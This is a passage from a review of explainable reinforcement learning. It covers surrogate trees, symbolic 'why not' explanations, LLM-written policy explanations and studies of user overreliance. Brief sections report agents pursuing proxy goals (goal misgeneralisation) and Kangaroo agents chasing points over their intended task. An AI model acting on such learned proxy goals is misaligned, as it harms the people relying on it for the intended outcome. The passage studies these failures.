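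Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in nested sequences such as "([])". When a transformer makes a prediction, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight it gives to each earlier symbol. They simplified the numbers that control attention by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. With just four directions left, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it.

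Another simplification gave all the attention to the single symbol with the highest weight. The resulting model was faithful to the original on both familiar and new patterns, but did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. An inspector who tested only the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Larger transformers trained on Java code gave similar results. The simplified and original models agreed less often on code in other programming languages than on Java. The drop in agreement was largest for a part of the network that helps repeat words from earlier in the code. After Friedman and colleagues simplified this part, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages. They found no clear drop for Java code with deeper nesting, so a new kind of input does not always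 make the two models agree less.

One possible reason for the gaps is that simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data, which may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With two dimensions left, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

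These experiments studied language models, so we can't infer from them how often surrogates of robot policies fail. But a distilled tree has an even weaker connection to the network, because it is fitted only to the network's actions.

### When behaviour is enough

A carer might reply that none of this matters in practice, because the residents are safe if the robot slows down whenever somebody is near, whether it responds to the person or the strip.

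This is correct as long as the robot stays in conditions like those in the log. In the first building, the person tree predicts the robot's speed perfectly, and the carers can plan around it. But they also need to know which changes would make the tree's predictions wrong. Strips don't appear in the tree, so somebody who relied on it would see no danger in repainting the floor.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define more precisely when behaviour is enough. They compare the intended goal with a *proxy goal*, such as going to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually is. A situation is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. If the robot only meets such situations, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly will do as well as one that pursues the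 intended goal.

They prove that standard training, which maximises average reward, can produce the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may well produce this agent. If the cheese is usually away from the corner after deployment, the agent will usually fail.

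The alternative is to look at the worst case. *Regret* is the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn in a situation and the reward that the agent earns. With V(π; θ) for the expected reward of policy π in situation θ, it is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

If an agent's regret is at most ε in every situation, its reward is within ε of the best possible, however often each situation occurs. Users could then rely on the agent's performance without knowing its reasons. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that current methods for reducing the worst regret made goal misgeneralisation less common but did not always prevent it. Their proof also requires that designers can train the agent in situations where the intended goal and other goals call for different actions, and reward it correctly there. It covers only the situations the designers have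 specified.

Even a very capable agent can act for the wrong reasons, because it can understand its environment and still have learned a goal that matches the intended one only during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which performs well under a wide range of changes must have learned how cause and effect work in its environment, but this result takes the agent's goal as given.

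The reason for a decision can matter even when it doesn't change the outcome. If race could be inferred perfectly from permitted features, a bail system that used race and one that used only those features could make the same decision about every defendant. People who object to the use of race would still want to know which system the court had bought, but they couldn't find out from the decisions or from a surrogate fitted to those decisions.

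## Learning a symbolic model of the task to answer "why not?"

The trees in the preceding sections imitate a policy, so they can show which action it takes but not what would have happened if it had taken another. Users often want to know about the alternative, as when one asked why the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* didn't walk left instead of jumping over the skull. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan and colleagues answer such questions by learning small parts of a symbolic model of the task. The answers look like those of model reconciliation, but the system learns the symbolic model afterwards, from samples.

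### Comparing the plan with the foil

The method needs a simulator, or some other model of the task that returns the next state and the cost for a given state and action. The user describes a foil, and the system runs it in the simulator. If one of the foil's actions fails, the system looks for a missing precondition. If the foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the system looks for the conditions that make the foil's cost high. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the agent could switch to it.

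The simulator can show that walking left fails, but not in terms a player would understand, because it stores the game state as an array of bytes. Users therefore supply *concepts*, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" or "skull on the left". For each concept, engineers use positive and negative examples to train a classifier that decides whether the concept holds in a given state.

### Finding a missing precondition

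The search for a precondition works by elimination:

1. List every concept that is absent from the state in which the foil failed. Any missing precondition must be on this list, provided that the user's concepts include it.
2. Draw a nearby state by taking random steps from a state on the plan or the foil.
3. Try the failed action there. If it works, delete every candidate that is absent from this state, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
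4. Repeat until the sampling budget runs out or no candidates remain.

The system adds the negation of each concept, so "no skull on the left" can be a candidate. If the other candidates are "holding the key" and "on a ladder", the system eliminates both when the agent walks left along a platform without the key. It keeps "no skull on the left" because walking into the skull kills the agent, and the researchers count death as a failed action. The system then explains that "move left" requires no skull on the left.

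A single counterexample is enough to eliminate a candidate, but no number of samples can prove that a survivor is a precondition.

### Finding out why the foil is expensive

When the foil works but costs too much, the system describes costs with an *abstract cost function*. For an action a and a set of concepts c, this is the lowest cost of the action in any state where the concepts hold:

$$C_{\text{abs}}(c, a) = \min\{\,C(s,a) : c \text{ holds in } s\,\}$$

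One such statement is "Attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500." For longer foils, the system adds up the minimum costs of the steps until the total exceeds the cost of the plan. If a foil has ten moves that cost at least 1 each and three pushes that cost at least 10 each, it costs at least 40, so a plan that costs 20 is better. The system starts with one concept per step and uses more only if necessary.

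Because the system estimates each minimum from samples, it may miss a state in which the action has a lower cost. The stated minimum can therefore be too high but never too low, so any error makes the foil look worse. The system has run this foil in the simulator, so its verdict on the foil still holds, but the general rule that the user takes away may be false.

### How sure the system can be

Sreedharan and colleagues give each explanation a probability, which they call *explanatory confidence*. As a simplified example, suppose a concept has a prior probability of 1/2 of being a precondition and the classifiers never make mistakes. Let p be the concept's base rate, the share of all sampled states in which it holds.

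If the concept is a precondition, it must hold in every state where the action works. If it isn't, the method assumes that it holds in those states as often as anywhere else, with probability p. When the action has worked in n sampled states and the concept held in all of them, the probability that it is a precondition is

$$P = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,p^n} = \frac{1}{1+p^n}$$

| Base rate | 10 samples | 50 samples | 500 samples |
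|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.995 | over 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Each sample adds little confidence in a concept that holds in almost every state, because the concept would probably have been present anyway. This explains the lowest confidence in the experiments, 0.511, which Sreedharan and colleagues obtained for a very common concept in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The original concepts for that game held in 0.05% to 20.6% of states, so their negations, such as "no skull on the left", held in up to 99.95%. At that rate, reaching a confidence of 0.95 under the simplified formula takes almost 5,900 samples, and the budget was 500.

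The system still chose the right concept, because the samples had contradicted all the others. The formula doesn't account for this, since it assesses each concept separately and ignores that the action failed. If the user's list is certain to contain the missing precondition, the only concept left must be the right one, and 0.511 is far too low. If the list may be incomplete, the low value is a fair warning, because an irrelevant concept with a base rate of 0.99 has a 61% chance of surviving 50 samples.

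Whoever deploys the system has to choose a confidence threshold below which it gives no explanation. An appendix reports a mean confidence of 0.504 for the three foils on the game's first screen, one of which is walking into the skull. This mean is inconsistent with a minimum of 0.511, but both figures are close to 1/2. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would have withheld the correct explanation about the skull.

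The full calculation also has to allow for classifier mistakes, because simple elimination sometimes removed the correct precondition after a classifier failed to detect it. Even a classifier that errs in 0.28% of states, the average for *Montezuma's Revenge*, has about a 75% chance of making at least one mistake in 500 states.

Concepts that occur together cause another problem. Suppose that in the care-home simulator, the corridor light is off exactly when the corridor is empty. "Light off" and "corridor empty" will then both remain as possible preconditions for driving on. The general formula accounts for this by replacing the base rate with the probability of the concept given all the others. Here that probability is 1, so the confidence in each concept stays at 1/2 however many samples the system draws. But for their experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues assumed that concepts were independent.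 Under that assumption, the confidence in each would reach 0.995 after 50 samples if both had a base rate of 0.9. They acknowledge that many of the concepts their participants supplied were correlated, and that some described the same thing.

### Tests on two games

Besides *Montezuma's Revenge*, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, each push costs 10 instead of 1 unless the player has first turned on a switch. In another, pushing the box costs 10 in certain pink cells.

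| Game | Explanations sought | Concepts, with negations | Mean classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Preconditions for four foils | 20 per screen | 99.72% |
| Sokoban with a switch | One precondition, one cost rule | 36 | 99.46% |
| Sokoban with pink cells | One cost rule | 64 | 99.34% |

The researchers chose the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves and collected those for Sokoban from 13 students who had tried the puzzles. The search found the correct precondition or cost rule in every case. Average confidence in the cost rules was above 0.99, because few actions cost 10, so each push that did was strong evidence.

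These results show that the method can recover simple rules from a simulator, but they provide no evidence about why any network acts as it does. The researchers produced both the foils and the Sokoban plans by playing the games. The system would have given the same answers if a planning program or a neural policy had produced the same plans, because the search never queries whatever produced them.

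### What the user studies measured

In the first study, 20 students saw two explanations of why a foil failed and chose the one they found more useful. One explanation showed the failed action and the state in which it failed, and the other named the missing precondition. Nineteen students chose the explanation that named the precondition.

In another 20 responses, participants compared a list of the exact cost of each action with an explanation that linked the costs to concepts. They preferred the concepts in 16 responses according to the main results, but in 14 according to the appendix. The difference matters because, if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. Participants also rated the completeness of their chosen explanation, with averages of 3.47 out of 5 for preconditions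 and 3.21 for costs. Some wanted to know more about the rules, such as which actions would have worked.

In the last study, people had to solve the Sokoban puzzle with the compulsory switch. Whenever they tried an action that wasn't allowed, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read which precondition was missing, and the other saw an importance map (saliency map) of the screen.

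| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

This is good evidence that preconditions help people learn a puzzle. Players who read that pushing requires the switch to be on have been told the rule they lacked. But the study did not ask anyone to predict or assess an agent's behaviour. The saliency maps came from a network trained on the puzzle, while the preconditions came from the puzzle itself. Participants could therefore do well with the preconditions without learning anything about the network.

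### The user's own words

Explanations can include only the concepts that somebody has supplied. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this makes it easy to produce explanations that feed users' confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Their safeguard is the confidence measure, which can rule out a favourite concept if the samples contradict it, but not a true precondition that has no influence on the policy. Carers who believe that the robot looks out for people will suggest the concept "somebody in the corridor" and probably not "corridor light on". The explanation will then confirm their belief in their own words, and it will be true of the corridor even if the concept has no influence on the policy.

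If the samples eliminate every candidate, the system reports that its vocabulary is incomplete. It can then ask the user for more concepts, perhaps showing a saliency map as a hint about where to look. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) describes a related system that learns a new concept from the user's positive and negative examples. Kambhampati and colleagues see this as part of a "vocabulary reconciliation" between person and machine, and add that a system with superhuman abilities might have to teach people concepts they lack.

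The system will not detect that a concept is missing from its vocabulary if another concept fits all the samples in its place. Suppose the robot can't cross a wet floor, nobody has supplied the concept "wet floor", and a cleaning trolley stands nearby whenever the floor is wet. "No trolley nearby" then holds in every state where the robot can drive. If the base rate of "no trolley nearby" is 0.9, the system will name the trolley as the obstacle with a confidence of 0.995 after 50 samples. The carer will then move the trolley and send the robot onto the wet floor.

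### Facts about the task and reasons of the policy

The rule about the skull is a fact about the game. However high the explanatory confidence, the rule explains the agent's choice only if the agent's decision process is sound for its model of the task. Sreedharan and colleagues introduce this confidence measure while discussing how accurately explanations reflect an agent's decision-making, but it applies only to the rule as a fact about the game.

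A network may have no model of the task. In that case, only the engineers have the simulator, and the network may avoid the foil for an unrelated reason. The experiments used a deterministic version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the same actions always have the same results, so an agent could reach the key by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. The explanation about the skull would be true, but the agent would still jump at the same point if the skull were gone.

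Some trained agents act for reasons that a model of the task would not suggest. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, the player should rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack, but Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize fighting the monkeys over the rescue. If a user asked why the agent didn't climb straight to the young kangaroo, a symbolic model might correctly answer that a monkey was in the way, but the agent may have stayed to earn points by punching monkeys.

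A policy can also depend on a mistaken expectation, which a correct model of the task will conceal. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained an agent to play blackjack using only a small, fixed set of past experiences. The agent overestimated how often another card would take its total above 21, which loses the game, so it stopped drawing too early. A symbolic model would contain the true odds, so it could not explain why the agent stopped.

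Yau and colleagues discovered the mistake because during training they had recorded which future states contributed to the agent's estimates of reward. They prove that one can't always reconstruct this information afterwards from the estimates alone. If the care-home robot can reach a resident through the lounge or the garden, and both routes lead to a total reward of 8, its estimate for the starting point is 8 whichever route it will take.

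One could reply that the skull is part of the reason after all. *BXRL* (2026) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton, who proposed that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should give a cause in the history of the first that is absent from the history of the second. If the agent died in training whenever it walked into the skull, those deaths helped shape the policy, so the skull is part of the jump's history.

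This is a fair defence, but it explains why training favoured jumping, not what the finished policy responds to. In the care home, the network may have learned from collisions with people to stop for the corridor light.

Evidence about a policy's own reasons has to come from examining the policy itself. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for a network that plays Sokoban without an explicit model of the puzzle. They trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity where the player would go and where it would push the boxes. They then altered this activity to favour a longer route than the one the network normally took. Depending on which layer they altered, the player walked the longer route in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded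 in at most about a third of attempts.

So the network formed plans that affected its moves. The assumption that the decision process is sound may therefore be roughly right for some networks, although the plans that Bush and colleagues found were often flawed. But nobody could have learned this from the rules of Sokoban, because they are the same whether or not a network plans.

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that if an agent's behaviour doesn't conform to the model, the explanation could lead people to place "undeserved trust" in the agent, and further tests would be necessary. They add that soundness doesn't matter for a *preference account*, which shows only that one decision is better than another, regardless of how the agent reached its decision.

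Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, would not accept this as an explanation of the agent. He argues that an explanation should give genuine insight into why an agent acted, which rules out plausible rationalisations of opaque policies. That standard is right for a carer deciding whether the robot can work unsupervised, but too strict for one who only wants to know whether to send the robot another way, because a true statement about the corridor answers that question.

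Even the word "requires" can mislead. A planner can't choose an action whose precondition is false in its model, but a network can choose any action at any time. The agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* can walk into the skull, and it dies if it does. "Driving on requires an empty corridor" means that driving into an occupied corridor counts as a failure, not that something stops the robot from doing it. A carer who took the sentence to describe a safety lock would wrongly believe that the robot couldn't drive into an occupied corridor.

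An explanation drawn from the policy's own runs can cause the opposite confusion. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, answer "when" and "why not" questions about teams of agents by recording the order in which the agents complete their tasks. Their method looks for the shortest rule that separates the situations in which the agents did a task from those in which they did not. One of their sample answers is that task A "must be completed" for agents 2 and 4 to complete task C. The runs show only that A came before C. The task may require this order, or these policies may just happen to follow it. A rescue coordinator who mistook the order for a requirement might delay help that the team could have given at once.

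## Turning the surrogate into prose

A single word such as "must" can turn an accurate record of an agent's runs into a false claim about its task. When a language model writes the whole explanation, there are many more chances for such errors. Zhang and colleagues still have good reasons to use one, because laypeople find prose easier to understand than a path through a decision tree, and the model needs no special training for the job.

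### From a path to a sentence

Zhang and colleagues use a search-and-rescue mission set in a grid of 20 rooms, where rubble may hide victims. They distil the policies of the engineer and the medic into decision trees with DAgger. To explain an action, a program writes the result of each test on the action's path through the tree as a line of text, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". These lines go into a prompt with a description of the game, an account of what the lines mean and three example explanations by a human expert.

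One of the expert's examples shows how much interpretation this involves. The path has 32 lines. Eighteen of them list rooms where the engineer or the medic is not, and only two report rubble. The engineer moves east, and the expert suggests that it may be heading for the nearer rubble. This is a sensible guess, but it singles out one line, and a different result on any of the 32 tests would have led to a different leaf. The expert adds that the engineer seems to be looking primarily for rubble. This engineer's strategy is actually to explore every room before clearing any, so a reader could easily get the wrong idea of how it generally behaves.

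*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, the first version of the work, says that the path contains rules the agent "may" have used, because the tree is only an approximation. The 2025 prompt omits this qualification and describes the features on the path as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". A language model that follows this prompt perfectly will present the tree's tests as the agent's reasons.

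The first version also told the language model that a feature missing from the path may be unimportant to the agent. In a sample conversation, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in a certain room. The language model replied that the victim was not among the medic's decision criteria and that this could be a flaw in its algorithm. This was probably close to the truth, since the researchers had written the policy to explore before rescuing anyone. But the corridor tree, which has no test for the light, shows that a missing test is weak evidence about a policy.

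The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. For the engineer that explores first, the two agreed in 83% of states, so the system would give no explanation in about one state in six. This rule prevents it from explaining actions that the agent did not take. But it also hides the tree's mistakes from users, who see only cases where the tree chose the right action and cannot tell whether it had the right reason.

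### One move, two strategies

The agents in these experiments follow one of three strategies. With the search strategy, they explore every room before they deal with rubble or victims. With the rescue strategy, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. With the fixed strategy, they ignore both and move in a set pattern.

In one example, the engineer moves east from room (1, 0). Both the search strategy and the rescue strategy lead to this move, so an observer can't tell from it which strategy the engineer is following, even though the next move will depend on the strategy. In the two trees, however, the search path mostly checks for unexplored rooms, whereas the rescue path checks for rubble.

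Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain ambiguous moves of this kind. It received either the path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the current state and action. An expert then judged whether each explanation identified the right strategy. The table also includes the fixed strategy:

| Agent's strategy | With the path | With sampled behaviour | With neither |
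|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous moves | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue, ambiguous moves | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Each search and rescue figure is based on only 20 explanations, but the difference between 18 correct answers and none is far too large to be due to chance.

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as a rescuer, which is what most people would expect in a disaster. When the agent really was a rescuer, this default let GPT-4 identify the strategy 70% of the time without any evidence of how the agent usually behaved. So when an agent does what people expect, a correct explanation is little evidence that the explanation was based on the agent's behavior.

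The path was less helpful for details. In the ambiguous search cases, 80% of the explanations named the right kind of goal, such as an unexplored room, but only 35% named the right room.

These results are also close to a best case for the method. The researchers wrote the policies themselves as short programs, so they had a known strategy to compare the explanations with. But the programs used the same features as the trees: explored rooms, rubble and victims. A neural policy may depend on features that the trees don't include.

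### Do better language models help?

GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may rely less on what they expect. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain 44 failures of agents trained to land the simulated spacecraft in LunarLander. They then removed the game's name from the prompt and reversed the description of the state. The explanations scored about as well as before, or slightly better, so the models did not need to recognise the game.

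This is encouraging, but GPT-5 did the scoring, and the task was different. The prompts contained the last 50 steps before each failure, with speeds and angles that often show what went wrong. The engineer's move east gives no comparable evidence of the engineer's strategy. Removing a game's name also doesn't remove the expectation that an agent is trying to do something sensible.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested how accurately language models answer questions about the facts that explanations of policies rely on, such as which action is best or whether a group of states contains a dead end. Their tests used a model checker, a program that can calculate the exact probability of reaching a goal from each state. Across seven tasks, Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the much smaller Gemma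 3 1B passed 43%, compared with 51% for random answers. Qwen3.5's pass rate ranged from 99% on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle to 59% on a scheduling task.

Gross and Spieker regard passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations. It may not be necessary for every explanation. "The robot waited because the light was on" can be faithful even if its author doesn't know that waiting was the best action. Knowledge of the task can even make an explanation less faithful. A language model with accurate information about the odds in blackjack might give a better reason for stopping than the one Yau and colleagues' agent acted on.

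Language models can also fail when they have an accurate description of the decision process. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested two models on behaviour trees, which are explicit structures of checks and actions for controlling robots. The prompts contained all the necessary information, but even the larger model had a low success rate at naming a valid cause. The study attributes this to the models' difficulty linking causes to later effects. This problem may well shrink as language models improve.

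### What readers gained and what they missed

To test whether the explanations help people, Zhang and colleagues recruited 29 participants, mostly university students. Each participant watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation was either GPT-4's version of the path, GPT-4's explanation from sampled behaviour, the lines of the path in plain template text, or an explanation by a human expert.

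GPT-4's versions of the path improved predictions substantially, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. The main text gives an odds ratio of 4.0 compared with no explanation. The appendix gives 14.2 for that comparison and 4.0 for the comparison with template text. The appendix is probably right, because 14.2 has the smallest standard error, and the comparison with no explanation should be the most precise, since there were far more answers without an explanation than with any one type. If someone is right a third of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 4.0 would raise this to 67%, and 14.2 would raise it to 88%.

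Answering the same question a second time may help by itself, but that can't explain why the path-based explanations also beat template text and explanations from sampled behaviour. The path-based explanations did not differ significantly from the expert's, but that test depended on only 16 cases in which one type led to a correct prediction and the other did not, so it doesn't show that the two are equally good.

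Better predictions do not prove that readers have understood the agent's reasons. For example, after GPT-4 explained the fixed strategy from sampled behaviour, it predicted the agent's next action correctly 65% of the time but never identified why the agent would take it. It had noticed that the agent moved north and south, and some moves were impossible at the edge of the grid.

In a separate task, participants chose the more helpful of two explanations. They clearly preferred GPT-4's versions of the path to the template text. But they liked its explanations from sampled behaviour just as much, although these were far worse for predicting actions, with an odds ratio of at least 14 in favour of the path. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation from sampled behaviour they had rated as equal or better did not fit the agent's strategy, but argued that it could have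 been right for a different agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people accept explanations too readily.

Participants also had to mark false information and illogical reasoning. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors. The odds ratio was 1.6, but its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10. The study therefore found no evidence that participants could detect errors, but it is too imprecise to rule out that they could.

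An earlier and larger study, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), points the same way. It collected 1,106 judgements from 40 participants. Half of the explanations generated from sampled behaviour contained invented facts or reasoning, but this made no significant difference to participants' preferences. In another part of the study, ten participants who could question the language model in a chat often assumed, much as GPT-4 had, that the agent would go straight for rubble and victims. Readers will therefore have little reason to doubt a false explanation that describes a searching agent as a rescuer, because it will tend to match what they already believe.

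Readers can't be relied on to find errors, so it is better to prevent them, and the path helps. In the 2023 experiments, errors of this kind occurred in 0% to 15% of explanations with the path, depending on the type of state, and in 12% to 60% without any information about the agent's behaviour. But a check for invented facts would pass "I waited because somebody was in the corridor" whenever somebody was there, even if that wasn't why the agent waited.

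Some researchers now train language models to write explanations. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) describes a system that does this with rewards designed to reflect people's differing opinions of the same explanation. The system leaves the agent's decision out of the prompt so that the explanation can't just restate it, which should make the explanations more informative. But if the rewards reflect people's tendency to rate unfaithful explanations too highly, training will make such explanations more common.

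### How a leaf's purity became the agent's certainty

Qian and colleagues also use a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe their surrogates. One of the resulting narratives concerns a moment in *MsPacman* when the tree that imitates the PPO network selects action 7. After three tests, the printed tree reaches the leaf described earlier, with 76,141 recorded states. The network chose action 7 in 75,899 of them, action 8 in 171 and action 6 in 71. The leaf's *purity* is the share of its states that have the most common action:

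$$\text{purity} = \frac{75{,}899}{76{,}141} \approx 99.7\%$$

In the narrative, this becomes "99.7% classification confidence", and then the claim that "the agent identifies this specific state configuration as a high-certainty scenario".

The word "confidence" is defensible if it refers to the tree. If a new state comes from the same distribution and reaches this leaf, the prediction "action 7" will match the network about 99.7% of the time. The claim about the agent does not follow. A network's certainty in a state s is the probability that it gives to its preferred action there:

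$$\text{certainty}(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

Qian and colleagues describe their runs as deterministic, which means that the network always takes its most probable action, however small the margin. Suppose it gives action 7 a probability of 0.36 and each of the other eight actions 0.08 in every state in the leaf. The leaf's purity would be 100%, although the network is far from certain. Conversely, a network could give its most probable action a probability of 0.99 in every state and still produce a leaf with 50% purity, if the tree's tests failed to separate the states where that action is 7 from those where it is 8.

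Purity also depends on how the tree divides the states, so a larger tree can have purer leaves even if the network stays the same. PPO networks output a probability for each action, so Qian and colleagues could have reported the network's actual certainty. They could also have kept the purity and described it correctly: "In 99.7% of the recorded states that pass the same three tests, the network chose action 7."

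The reason given in the narrative has a similar problem. According to the narrative, the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded a threshold and two other features fell below theirs, but those thresholds come from the tree. The language model was prompted to give a reason in terms of the game, which it could not do because nobody knows what the features mean.

Another narrative describes the linear regression and attributes action 7 to "a specific balance between the state variables". The balance is a weighted sum that comes to 6.76, which the surrogate rounds to 7. The network does not choose its action by rounding such a sum.

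The language model did roughly what the prompts required, so these are not hallucinations in the usual sense. Qian and colleagues asked it to explain the agent's decision by tracing the surrogate's calculation, and their prompt for the tree lists the number and distribution of samples in a leaf as "confidence metrics". The simplest remedy is to change these instructions, though a more capable language model might object to them. If the care-home robot's display reads "99.7% certain that the corridor is clear", a carer may decide not to watch the robot, even though the number describes only how a tree sorted some old recordings.

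### Faithful enough for which purpose?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no post hoc method can guarantee that its explanations represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough to be *useful*", which depends on its purpose and audience. People explain the behaviour of other people, pets and robots by attributing thoughts to them. These explanations may be inaccurate, but they help people plan their own actions.

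This is a good defence when the purpose is to anticipate a teammate. A rescuer who reads that the engineer is exploring can expect it to pass some rubble and plan accordingly. The study with 29 participants tested roughly this use, and the explanations helped. If an explanation is wrong, the rescuer will probably notice within a few moves and lose little time.

An inspector who has to approve the care-home robot is in a different position, because they usually decide before the robot meets the unusual situations that matter most and may never see the consequences. An explanation that predicts the robot's behaviour on every ordinary day gives no assurance about the day when the corridor bulb fails. Similarly, an owner can live happily with a dog while believing that it feels guilty about the sofa, but nobody would certify it as a guide dog without testing it in traffic.

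*Faithfulness* can mean different things for these two purposes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies driving systems that write out their reasoning, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded reasoning and actions alone, but to assess mechanistic faithfulness they must intervene in the system's intermediate computations. A rescuer needs at most the behavioural kind, but an inspector who wants to rely on the robot's reasons needs evidence from interventions. The inspector could instead approve the robot based on extensive behavioural tests, but then the explanation adds nothing to the justification for approval.

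Engineers repairing the robot also need to know the real cause. If they believe it waits for people, they may respond to a near miss by improving how well it detects people, and the robot will still depend on the light.

Even when people use the explanation to predict what the robot will do, how faithful it must be depends on the consequences of a wrong prediction. A carer who reads "the robot waits when somebody is in the corridor" can use this to estimate when the drinks will arrive, but should not rely on it when deciding whether to step out in front of the robot.

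## Whether people are reassured too much

A carer who steps out in front of the robot because of something on its display is relying on it, and few studies of explanations measure this. Researchers more often ask people what they think of the explanation. At least four responses need separate measurements:

- *Liking* is how clear, satisfying or convincing people find the explanation.
- *Trust* is how far people say they would rely on the policy.
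- *Prediction* is how often people correctly foresee what the policy will do.
- *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the policy's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *Overreliance* is the share of its wrong decisions that people accept.

Overreliance can be high even when results look good. If the robot makes 10 wrong decisions out of 200 and a carer accepts 9 of them, the carer's overreliance is 90%, even though the two together get 191 decisions right.

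The four responses do not always go together. Zhang and colleagues found that people liked some explanations that hardly helped them predict what the agent would do. They also found no evidence that people could spot invented facts. Ratings of an explanation therefore cannot reveal false reassurance, which concerns people's confidence in the policy.

### Law students and a bail model

The clearest evidence of false reassurance comes from the bail study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which measured trust. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use for bail decisions. The students most often ruled out race and gender and favored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built the model described earlier, which used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates, and fitted three explanations to it.

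In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. The instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
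| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Everyone judged the same model, so the differences in their judgments came from what they read. The fidelity scores are too similar to explain those differences, and the students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared. The students had paid attention to the explanations and drawn a natural conclusion. But by Theorem 3.1, even perfect fidelity would not have established that the model ignored race. The warning implied this, but perhaps too abstractly for the students to apply it.

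The groups were small. The percentages correspond to 1 student out of 11, 1 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and probably 8 out of 9, which leaves one student unaccounted for. Even so, a difference as large as the one between 9.1% and 88% would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such experiments. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so we don't know whether naming the approved features made the explanation more persuasive.

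The other six students could explore different explanations of the model interactively. They could ask, for instance, how the model treats defendants of different races, and see separate rules for each race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result makes sense because separate rules for each race show that race matters. However, users have to know what to ask, and carers are as unlikely to ask about the corridor light as to supply it as a concept.

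The bail model was a classifier, not a policy that acts step by step. The students only said what they would do, and they had no acceptable model for comparison. The study therefore shows that a misleading explanation can win approval for a model that people reject when they see its rules, but not how well people tell good models from bad ones.

### Explanations without content

The law students responded to what the explanations contained, but an explanation may also increase trust when it gives no information. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a person asked people at a library copying machine for permission to copy five pages first. Of those given no reason, 60% agreed, compared with 94% of those told that the person was in a rush and 93% of those given the empty reason that the person had to make copies.

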